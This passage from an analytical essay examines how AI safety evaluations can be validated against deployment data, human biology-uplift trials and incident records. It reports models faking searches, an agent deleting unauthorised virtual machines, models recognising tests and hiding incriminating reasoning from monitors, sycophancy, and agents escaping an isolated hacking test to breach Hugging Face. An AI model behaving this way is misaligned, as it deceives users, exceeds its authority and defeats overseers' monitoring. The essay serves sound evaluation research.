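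The simulation beat rate forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, with a p-value of 0.047. But the researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected a programming error in those forecasts after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts as registered before release, the p-value was 0.13.

### The calculator error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their auditor would have discovered it before release. For GPT-5.4, however, the rate forecast by the simulation was 21 times too low.

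To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. This kept the users and topics the same, so any large gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated setting. Most of the biggest errors came from the setting, and with a perfect one, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and they have since fixed it.

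OpenAI later reported that for GPT-5.5 the median error of this kind was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. But the same changes made it impossible to check the original GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly against what happened. Because the method keeps improving, nobody has a long record of forecasts to judge it by.

The actual rate also changes over time. Within a single deployment, misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 over two weeks in March, and a different two weeks might have made some forecasts look more accurate and others less.

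### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the same method with WildChat. They had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 of its conversations from 2023 and 2024, and compared the graded rates of misbehaviour with those from real traffic.

The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Williams and colleagues compared data sources on three models and found an average error of 2.4-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly ranked two models by their rate of a given misbehaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful for a free public dataset, but it would be weak evidence for approving a particular model.

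The forecasts were worst for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic work, where a model uses tools over several steps. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that ratio, since the average error they report for all misalignment categories together is only 3.6-fold. The weakness still matters because these six categories made up about three-quarters of the misbehaviour that graders found in GPT-5.4's real traffic.

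WildChat came from people using ChatGPT, so it may suit OpenAI's models better than others. Nobody has checked WildChat forecasts against the private traffic of any developer other than OpenAI.

### Why WildChat agrees with Petri

WildChat agreed much more closely with Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing severe misbehaviour, than with real traffic. The WildChat and Petri rankings of 11 models had a rank correlation of 0.973. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked OpenAI's models on each category of misbehaviour, the WildChat ranking and the ranking from real traffic had an average correlation of 0.57. The difference may be partly because the 11 models came from several developers and varied more than OpenAI's recent models do.

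Sheahan and Carroll give two possible explanations for the correlation: a general safety tendency, or a Petri score that mostly reflects ordinary failures. The size of the correlation doesn't show which is right. Suppose ordinary failures account for 95% of the variation in Petri's scores, and severe misbehaviour, unrelated to them, accounts for the other 5%. A perfect measure of ordinary failures would then correlate at about 0.97 with Petri's scores but provide no information about severe misbehaviour.

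If the first explanation were right, different kinds of misbehaviour should tend to rise and fall together. But between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 13 of the 20 rates rose and seven fell. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of agent benchmarks, refusing harmful tasks had little correlation with avoiding blackmail, which also counts against a strong general tendency. Neither result is decisive, because closely related models may differ only in small ways and Wang and colleagues tested few models.

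The content of WildChat is another reason for doubt. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, which gives a model little opportunity to evade oversight.

Release date could also explain some of the agreement, because both sets of scores showed a similar trend over time. If each set had a correlation of 0.9 with release date, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.81 between them. A good deal of the agreement would still be unexplained, so it probably isn't due only to newer models being better.

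Researchers could repeat the comparison using only Petri's results on severe behaviour, such as deception and evading oversight. If the correlation stayed near 0.97, the first explanation would look much stronger. Until someone does this, the second explanation is the safer assumption, and agreement with Petri shouldn't count as evidence that ordinary chat can reveal dangerous models.

### What the deployment count misses

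Deployment data is closer to real harm than a benchmark is, but it still depends on a grader. Here the same grader scores both the forecast and the outcome, so some of its errors could go unnoticed. OpenAI found an error of this kind in another evaluation, Challenging Prompts. GPT-5.5 appeared to do worse than its predecessor on hateful content, but the cause was requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow.

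Graders are also worse at recognising misbehaviour that their instructions don't describe. OpenAI tested this on the monitor that checks its staff's coding agents, which rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. When researchers removed a category's description from the monitor's instructions, 95% of the cases it had rated 3 still got at least a 2, but fewer than half still got a 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they might miss many examples of a new problem.

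The count also leaves out a lot of traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, the coding product Codex, software that calls the models directly, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats and users who had opted out of having their data used to improve models. People may well choose a Temporary Chat for the subjects they least want on record. Misbehaviour concentrated in the excluded traffic could be common and still be missing from both the forecast and the outcome.

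Rare failures are also hard to measure. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so if each had just one conversation a week, that failure would happen about 50 times a week.

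Finally, grading replies doesn't measure the harm they cause. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, but we can't tell from that figure whether anyone acted on the advice or could have found it elsewhere.

The gap between misbehaviour and damage is smaller when a model can act for itself. OpenAI simulated its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent and forecast that seriously unwanted actions would be more common than with GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use then found increases of a similar size. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it ran the clean-up on three others, and unsaved work may have been lost. The agreement between the forecast and the monitoring is good evidence for the simulation, although OpenAI built the model and also ran the forecast, the monitor and the comparison.

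### Models that recognise a test

An evaluation may fail to predict behaviour in deployment if the model can tell the two apart. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that this has become more common and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. OpenAI researchers write that this awareness has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify conversations as tests or real use. They also used monitors to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee it.

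| Measure | Alignment evaluations | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the conversation as a test | 99–100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 62–76% | 0.12% |

In simulated deployments, all three rates were within 2.6 times those in real traffic. The separate copy classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same percentage as for real conversations.

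Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one. The separate copy mostly relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions, and the model being tested might notice them without changing its behaviour. But if its behaviour does change, the effect on an evaluation can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the conversations it takes to be real and 0.5% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in about 0.5% of tests and 4.8% of real conversations. Even with perfect grading, the evaluation would underestimate the real rate almost ninefold.

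Simulation reduces this problem, but the graders for dishonest behaviour rely heavily on the model's reasoning, and that reasoning may become less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra may be better behaved, as other tests in the card suggest, but some of the fall in flags could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects.

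The same change makes evaluation awareness harder to measure. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Astra said it was being evaluated much more often than Sol did. Because Astra writes down less of what it is doing, its true rate of evaluation awareness may be even higher.

### When users approve of the misbehaviour

Developers can also measure whether users like the replies in deployment, which needs no grader. In April 2025, OpenAI released a bad update partly because of this measure.

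An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

Before the release, the update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users who got the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good results from the evaluations and the A/B test, and it gave the results more weight.

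A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, so approval is a reasonable way to find bad replies that users notice, but it works poorly for bad replies that they enjoy. Someone who wants to send a furious message to a relative, for example, will probably prefer a chatbot that offers to help over one that suggests waiting until morning. Approval is therefore an incomplete measure of harm, and for some kinds of harm, users approve more of the more harmful reply.

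The A/B tests were also contaminated, because they counted the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users that the update had added to the signals the model was trained to maximise. A good result was therefore partly a sign that the training had worked, but OpenAI took it as evidence that the model was fit to release.

Deployment simulation would have helped only if someone had written a grading prompt for sycophancy or the auditor had noticed the problem unprompted. OpenAI's list of categories now includes emotional reliance, which covers replies that encourage harmful dependence on the chatbot. The simulation forecast a slight fall in this category for GPT-5.4, but the real rate more than doubled (see the earlier table). Perhaps dependence develops over many exchanges with the new model, whereas the simulation generates only one reply. However, simulating several turns did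 not meaningfully improve Williams and colleagues' forecasts, so there may be another cause.

Even with an accurate count of sycophantic replies, OpenAI would not have known how many people quit a job, stopped a treatment or broke with their family because of such a reply.

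## Human trials and recorded incidents as the criterion

Human trials and incident records are closer measures of real harm than a count of bad replies. But researchers can use only safe tasks in a trial, and incident records cover only harm that someone noticed and reported.

### Two studies of biology novices

Two studies from 2026 tested whether the models available in mid-2025 help people with little biology experience do work that could also serve an attacker. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used written and computer tasks from eight benchmarks. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between using several models and using the internet alone. Another 47, who could program, did coding and design tasks under one condition or the other, usually one task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for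 the longest tasks.

After adjustment, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with models, a factor of about 3.4. The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with LLMs and the internet or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five hands-on laboratory tasks that represent parts of the process of producing a virus. The main outcome was completing three core tasks, and assessors didn't know which group the results came from. Four of the 77 participants with LLMs completed all three, as did five of the 76 without.

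| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Written, multiple-choice and computer problems | Hands-on laboratory work |
| Time | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Models' safeguards | On | Safety classifiers off |
| Success without models | About 5% of answers | 6.6% of people |
| Success with models | Just over 17% of answers | 5.2% of people |
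| Ratio (95% interval) | About 3.4 (roughly 2.4 to 5.3) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The interval of 2.4 to 5.3 comes from applying the published odds ratios to a starting accuracy of 5%. It barely overlaps the laboratory trial's interval, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the studies. An evaluation that flagged these models as dangerous to give to novices would look right if checked against the written tasks, but would have no clear support from the laboratory trial.

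### What the laboratory result leaves open

The main laboratory result depends on only nine people, so the lack of clear support is not a contradiction. If two more participants with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.2. The interval covers effects ranging from a three-quarters cut in a novice's chances of finishing to a 2.6-fold increase.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The tasks were much harder than expected, and they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the sample-size formula for screening trials, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

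The researchers therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggests that models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models most likely provide a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with no benefit.

Whether the laboratory trial justifies labelling the models negative depends on how much uplift counts as dangerous. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend designing a trial around the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold improvement as an example. The trial's results make a fivefold improvement unlikely, so the models would be negative on that criterion. But the results can't rule out a doubling. If a doubling would matter for safety, a validation study should treat the models as unclassified rather than negative.

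Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift by dividing performance with a model by performance without it. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new ability. That inference is risky in a small trial. If each unaided novice has a 6.6% chance of success, a control group of ten will contain no successes about half the time. A single success in the group using the model would then make the ratio infinite, even if the model had no effect.

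### Differences besides the criterion

The studies differed in more than the outcome they measured, although some of the differences can't explain the gap. Both gave participants similar models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The laboratory participants' models had no safety classifiers, which should have made the models more useful. Safeguards were a weak obstacle in the other study, where 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of trouble getting past them.

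The difference in scoring probably matters more. Zhang and colleagues scored each problem separately, so help with any one of them could raise the average. A laboratory participant had to finish all three core tasks. The models gave usable instructions for one of these tasks but often made errors on another, and help with one couldn't make up for getting stuck on the other.

People also got less from the models than the models could provide. On one molecular-biology benchmark, the best model alone scored 0.49, while novices using models scored 0.25. In the laboratory, 40% of the participants with models never gave the models an image, and heavier users did no better on the one task with enough successes to check. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure teaches things that text doesn't.

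Comparisons within each study are easier to interpret because the people and models stay the same. In the laboratory, the success ratio was 0.79 for the three core tasks together but 1.25 for one of them, which 69% of the group with models and 55% of the other group completed. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Researchers who had chosen progress as their criterion would have reported that models help. However, the same people appear at every step, so these aren't 21 independent results.

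The control group's resources can also change the result. On a benchmark about human pathogens, novices scored 0.41 with models and 0.10 without. On a virology design task, they scored 0.53 with models and 0.58 without. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key research paper for the design task, which may have left little for the models to add. They also accidentally omitted part of the instructions, so the design result is less reliable.

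### From the laboratory to an attack

Finishing the laboratory tasks is also a surrogate outcome. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention and then complete many steps that the trial didn't test. But an attacker might be more skilled, more patient or better at using models than the average undergraduate. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, and newer models may help more.

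Nobody can ethically run the trial that would close this gap. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how similar tasks are to each other and checking whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar ones. They suggest requiring the prediction to explain at least a quarter of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. This would improve on choosing a safe task by intuition. However, researchers can't include the dangerous task in these checks, so extending the prediction to it still depends on judgement.

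They also suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores, because trials take months and models change faster. The prediction formula gives each benchmark its own weight, so estimating the weights for five benchmarks would require trials of far more than five models. Two studies of largely the same models fall far short of that number.

### What incident records contain

Incident records are not limited to safe tasks, because they document harm that has already happened. The AI Incident Database is a public collection built mainly from news reports. It added 148 incidents between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The largest group was scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents, followed by political influence, with 25. Eleven involved chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar dangers, and another 11 involved AI agents or cybersecurity.

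Atherton, who edits the database, warns against reading these numbers as the frequency of harm. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because reports about its election led him to search the local press and work backwards. Some of the new entries describe events from 2023 or earlier, so a researcher who mistook an entry's date for the date of the harm could attribute old incidents to new models.

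Totals over several years have the same weakness. Incident reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 (Booth 2026, in TIME), but more people were also using AI and more journalists were writing about it.

Recorded incidents also have to be classified before they can serve as a criterion. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* introduces a tracker in which language models classify about 1,600 of the database's incidents by cause, type of risk and severity. To check the classifications, two human experts independently rated ten incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.31 for their agreement on severity. If experts disagree this much about severity after reading the same reports, which incidents count as positives under a rule such as "count only severe harm" will depend on the rater.

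The update concludes that the best language models match human reliability, but the comparison favours the models. The researchers compared each model with the verdict the two experts reached after discussion, while comparing the experts with each other. The agreed verdict should contain fewer mistakes than either expert's first attempt, so a model only as good as one expert would seem to do better than the human baseline. The researchers also used the same ten incidents to revise the instructions for one of the classifications. They plan a larger study, with some incidents held back for testing.

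### What the law counts as an incident

Legal reporting duties could provide more complete records, although lawmakers wrote them to inform regulators, not to validate evaluations. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
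- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's SB 53 is narrower. It applies to developers of the most advanced models and covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights
- death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage
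- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A chatbot that contributed to one user's death could therefore be labeled positive under the EU definition and negative under California's SB 53. Deepfake scams, the largest group of incidents added to the database over the summer, would rarely qualify under SB 53.

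Outside researchers may not see the reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that reports under the EU Act go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them, and that California doesn't require public disclosure either.

### Counts, exposure and attribution

Suppose one chatbot has 12 recorded incidents and 400 million users, and another has 6 incidents and 50 million users. The first has twice as many incidents but a much lower rate, 0.03 per million users compared with 0.12. A validation study that used the counts would label the wrong chatbot as riskier. The second chatbot's rate is four times as high, but with so few incidents, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 12.

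Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that a raw count combines:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harm that someone records.

If journalists report 30% of the first chatbot's incidents and 10% of the second's, the true totals are 40 and 60, and the second chatbot's rate is 12 times as high. Researchers seldom know these shares. Mengesha and colleagues therefore prefer to follow one type of harm over time, because a bias that stays constant doesn't affect the trend. This is less useful for validation, which has to compare models, because a famous model and an obscure one are unlikely to get the same attention.

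Exposure can be hard to define too. The number of users is a reasonable measure for bad health advice, but for help with weapons the relevant number is how many people try to get it. A model could have no recorded incidents because it refuses, because its answers are useless or because no attacker has tried to use it.

The unit of counting can matter even more. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. But three of the 2025 entries each summarised many cases, so the estimated number of conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, an increase of at least 5,000-fold.

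Three more of those 12 entries were safety tests that had provoked bad replies. Validating an evaluation against the database would partly mean comparing it with other evaluations, a form of criterion contamination.

Researchers also have to attribute each incident to a model. Many entries describe a "purported" deepfake without naming the software that made it. Incidents involving ChatGPT are easier to attribute because someone can find the conversation, although a news report may omit the version. Researchers who use attributed incidents as the criterion will therefore count more positives among popular chatbots than among image or voice tools that people run privately.

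### When safeguards reverse the result

Even a complete incident record can make a good evaluation look bad if developers act on the evaluation's results. Suppose an evaluation flags ten of 20 models. Without safeguards, each flagged model would have a 60% chance of causing a serious incident, and each unflagged model a 20% chance. The developers add safeguards to the flagged models, which reduces their risk to 10%, and leave the others alone. On average, one flagged model and two unflagged models would then cause a serious incident, so the evaluation would seem to have flagged the safer models even though it correctly identified the riskier ones.

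| | No safeguards | Safeguards on flagged models |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged models that cause an incident | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Unflagged models that cause an incident | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 6/8 = 75% | 1/3 = 33% |
| Apparent specificity | 8/12 = 67% | 8/17 = 47% |

With safeguards, a flag seems to be a sign of safety. The evaluation prevented five incidents on average, but someone who looked only at the outcomes would recommend dropping it.

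If the researchers knew that the safeguards had reduced the risk to a sixth, they could multiply the flagged models' incidents by six. But they would need to learn the safeguards' effect from some other source. There is also about a one-in-three chance that none of the ten flagged models causes an incident, in which case the adjusted count would still be zero.

Randomly withholding safeguards from half of the flagged models would show how much harm such models cause without them, but no responsible developer would do this for a model that might help build a weapon. It may be acceptable for milder harms. Developers could also record what the safeguards stopped. If a classifier blocks 300 serious attempts to misuse one model and five to misuse another that is used about as much, the difference is informative even though neither model caused any harm. However, a blocked attempt shows that someone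 wanted to misuse the model, but not whether the model could have helped them.

Another option is to compare models just above and just below the threshold, since their underlying risks should be similar. This would mostly measure how well the safeguards work, and there may be too few such models even for that.

### What a clean record can establish

If nothing has gone wrong in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the probability of harm in each trial is about 3/n. The limit is the probability p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

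(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" for medical researchers in 1983. Kaur applies the same reasoning to AI benchmarks and finds that ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 clean results. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about 3 million.

A small benchmark run with no failures barely distinguishes between two low failure rates. Kaur calculates that if a model fails either 0.1% or 0.05% of the time, 520 prompts without a failure multiply the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. A single failure among the 520 would multiply them by 1.54. A run with no failures is more informative when failures are expected to be common, because it is then more surprising.

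The bound is much weaker when each trial is a whole model. If 20 flagged models have caused no catastrophe, each could still have had a 14% chance of causing one. That calculation assumes investigators would have traced every catastrophe to its model. If they would have traced only one in five, the bound rises to about 70%. The calculation also assumes the models are alike, so the record of 20 older models provides little reassurance about a more capable one.

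### The Hugging Face breach

Even a well-documented incident can be hard to label. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, partly with ExploitGym, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. AI agents running on the models escaped that environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes this to the models' attempts to solve their test problems.

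Two models took part in the breach. OpenAI says most of the activity came from a research model it never intended to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also got into Hugging Face's systems but played a smaller part. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) attributes the breach to a single autonomous agent, so a reader relying on it would not know there were two models to label.

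OpenAI had turned off some of both models' normal safeguards to measure their full abilities, and the Sol agents ran without the classifiers used in the commercial version. Sol therefore counts as having caused harm if the study's cases are bare models, but not if they are products, because the version customers could buy did not cause the harm.

A study could count this case as one incident, as the AI Incident Database does, or as four affected organisations. The database's *Incident 1604* (2026) lists OpenAI and Hugging Face as the harmed parties, and OpenAI also describes unauthorised use of an account at another company and of a customer's application at a third. In a statement quoted by OODA Loop (2026), Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*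 (2026) mentions more than 17,000 recorded events in the attackers' log, but logged events would be a poor unit for comparing this case with a scam or an injury.

The legal definitions don't give an obvious answer either. No injuries have been reported, so SB 53's categories that require death or injury don't seem to apply. Its category for deceptive models might apply, but lawyers could argue about whether agents that bypassed their containment had "deceived" OpenAI and whether the test was designed to provoke that behaviour.

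An incident's label can also depend on when data collection ends. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were involved, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A researcher who stopped collecting records on 20 July would have included the incident but been unable to attribute it to a model.

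Before the breach, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, rated Sol High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had also said that the model did not reach the Critical level, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* reported. If a model counts as positive for playing any part in the breach, Sol is a true positive for a study that treats High as a flag and a false negative for one that requires Critical. If only the model that did most of the damage counts, or only commercial products, the High rating is a false positive and the absence of a Critical rating is correct. The research model isn't one of the three models the system card rates, so a study limited to released models would leave out the one that did most of the damage.

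In OpenAI's honeypot tests, Sol attacked decoys. OpenAI published those results in September, when it already knew what Sol had done in the breach, so they aren't clearly a successful prediction of it.

The evaluation also created the opportunity for harm. Developers run more hacking tests on their strongest models, with safeguards turned off, so these models have more chances to cause this kind of incident. A weaker model that never took the test could not have escaped from it. A comparison of incident rates would have to count testing as exposure, just like use by customers.

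### Must the criterion be real harm?

With so many ways to substitute a convenient outcome for the one that matters, it is tempting to accept nothing less than real harm. The argument would go like this:

1. A safety evaluation exists to identify models that would cause real harm.
2. An evaluation is valid only if its results agree with the outcome it exists to identify.
3. Benchmarks, model organisms, graded replies and human trials can all disagree with real harm.
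4. So only real harm can validate a safety evaluation.

Premise 1 is plausible, but the word "would" matters because an evaluation used to decide when to add safeguards should identify models that would cause harm without them. Harm that occurs with safeguards in place is a different outcome, so safeguards can reverse the result of a validation study. The premise also doesn't fit decisions about how closely to guard a model's weights, which depend on what the model can do without safeguards.

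Premise 3 is true, and the heart drugs tested in CAST are a good reason to take it seriously. But recorded harm can also differ from real harm. Incident databases miss cases, include tests and depend on what journalists and editors look for. If a possible mismatch were enough to disqualify a criterion, it would also disqualify every incident record, leaving no way to validate anything.

Premise 2 is the weak point. If it requires direct agreement with observed harm, it assumes the conclusion. It is reasonable if agreement can be a matter of degree and the evidence for it can be indirect. For example, an evaluator might show that a test predicts correct answers, that correct answers help novices in the laboratory, and that most would-be attackers lack laboratory skill. Each step could fail, and the biology studies suggest that the second may be weaker than many people assumed. Those studies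 provided useful information about the evaluation without anyone being harmed.

The usual reply to the argument is that nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out whether an evaluation works. This is right, and one catastrophe would be too little data to tell anyway. If one of 20 models caused a catastrophe and the evaluation had flagged it, the measured sensitivity would be 100%, but with one case the 95% confidence interval would run from 2.5% to 100%.

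Someone who insists on real harm as the criterion is also right that weak evidence doesn't become stronger because better evidence is unavailable. Developers can't wait for complete evidence, so they have reason to act without it, and perhaps to act more cautiously as a result. But that doesn't justify describing an evaluation as validated against catastrophe when researchers have only compared it with a quiz.

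The reply also does not apply to harms that happen often. Scams, dangerous responses to people in distress, and agents that delete the wrong files are common enough to study without waiting for a disaster. Researchers should validate evaluations of these harms against real outcomes, correcting for exposure and safeguards.

An evaluation that predicts common harms may also help predict rare ones with similar causes. For example, if it predicts which agents ignore the limits of a task and delete someone's files, it might also predict which would attack a company's servers. It would be much less useful for predicting which models could help make a pathogen.

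Near misses can help validate evaluations. Aviation and nuclear power have improved safety partly by monitoring incidents systematically, and an agent's escape from a test environment is a plausible early step towards much worse outcomes. Escapes are probably also more common than catastrophes, so researchers could compare evaluations with them sooner. But someone has to recognise a near miss. OpenAI's monitoring picked up unusual activity from an ExploitGym test on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped.
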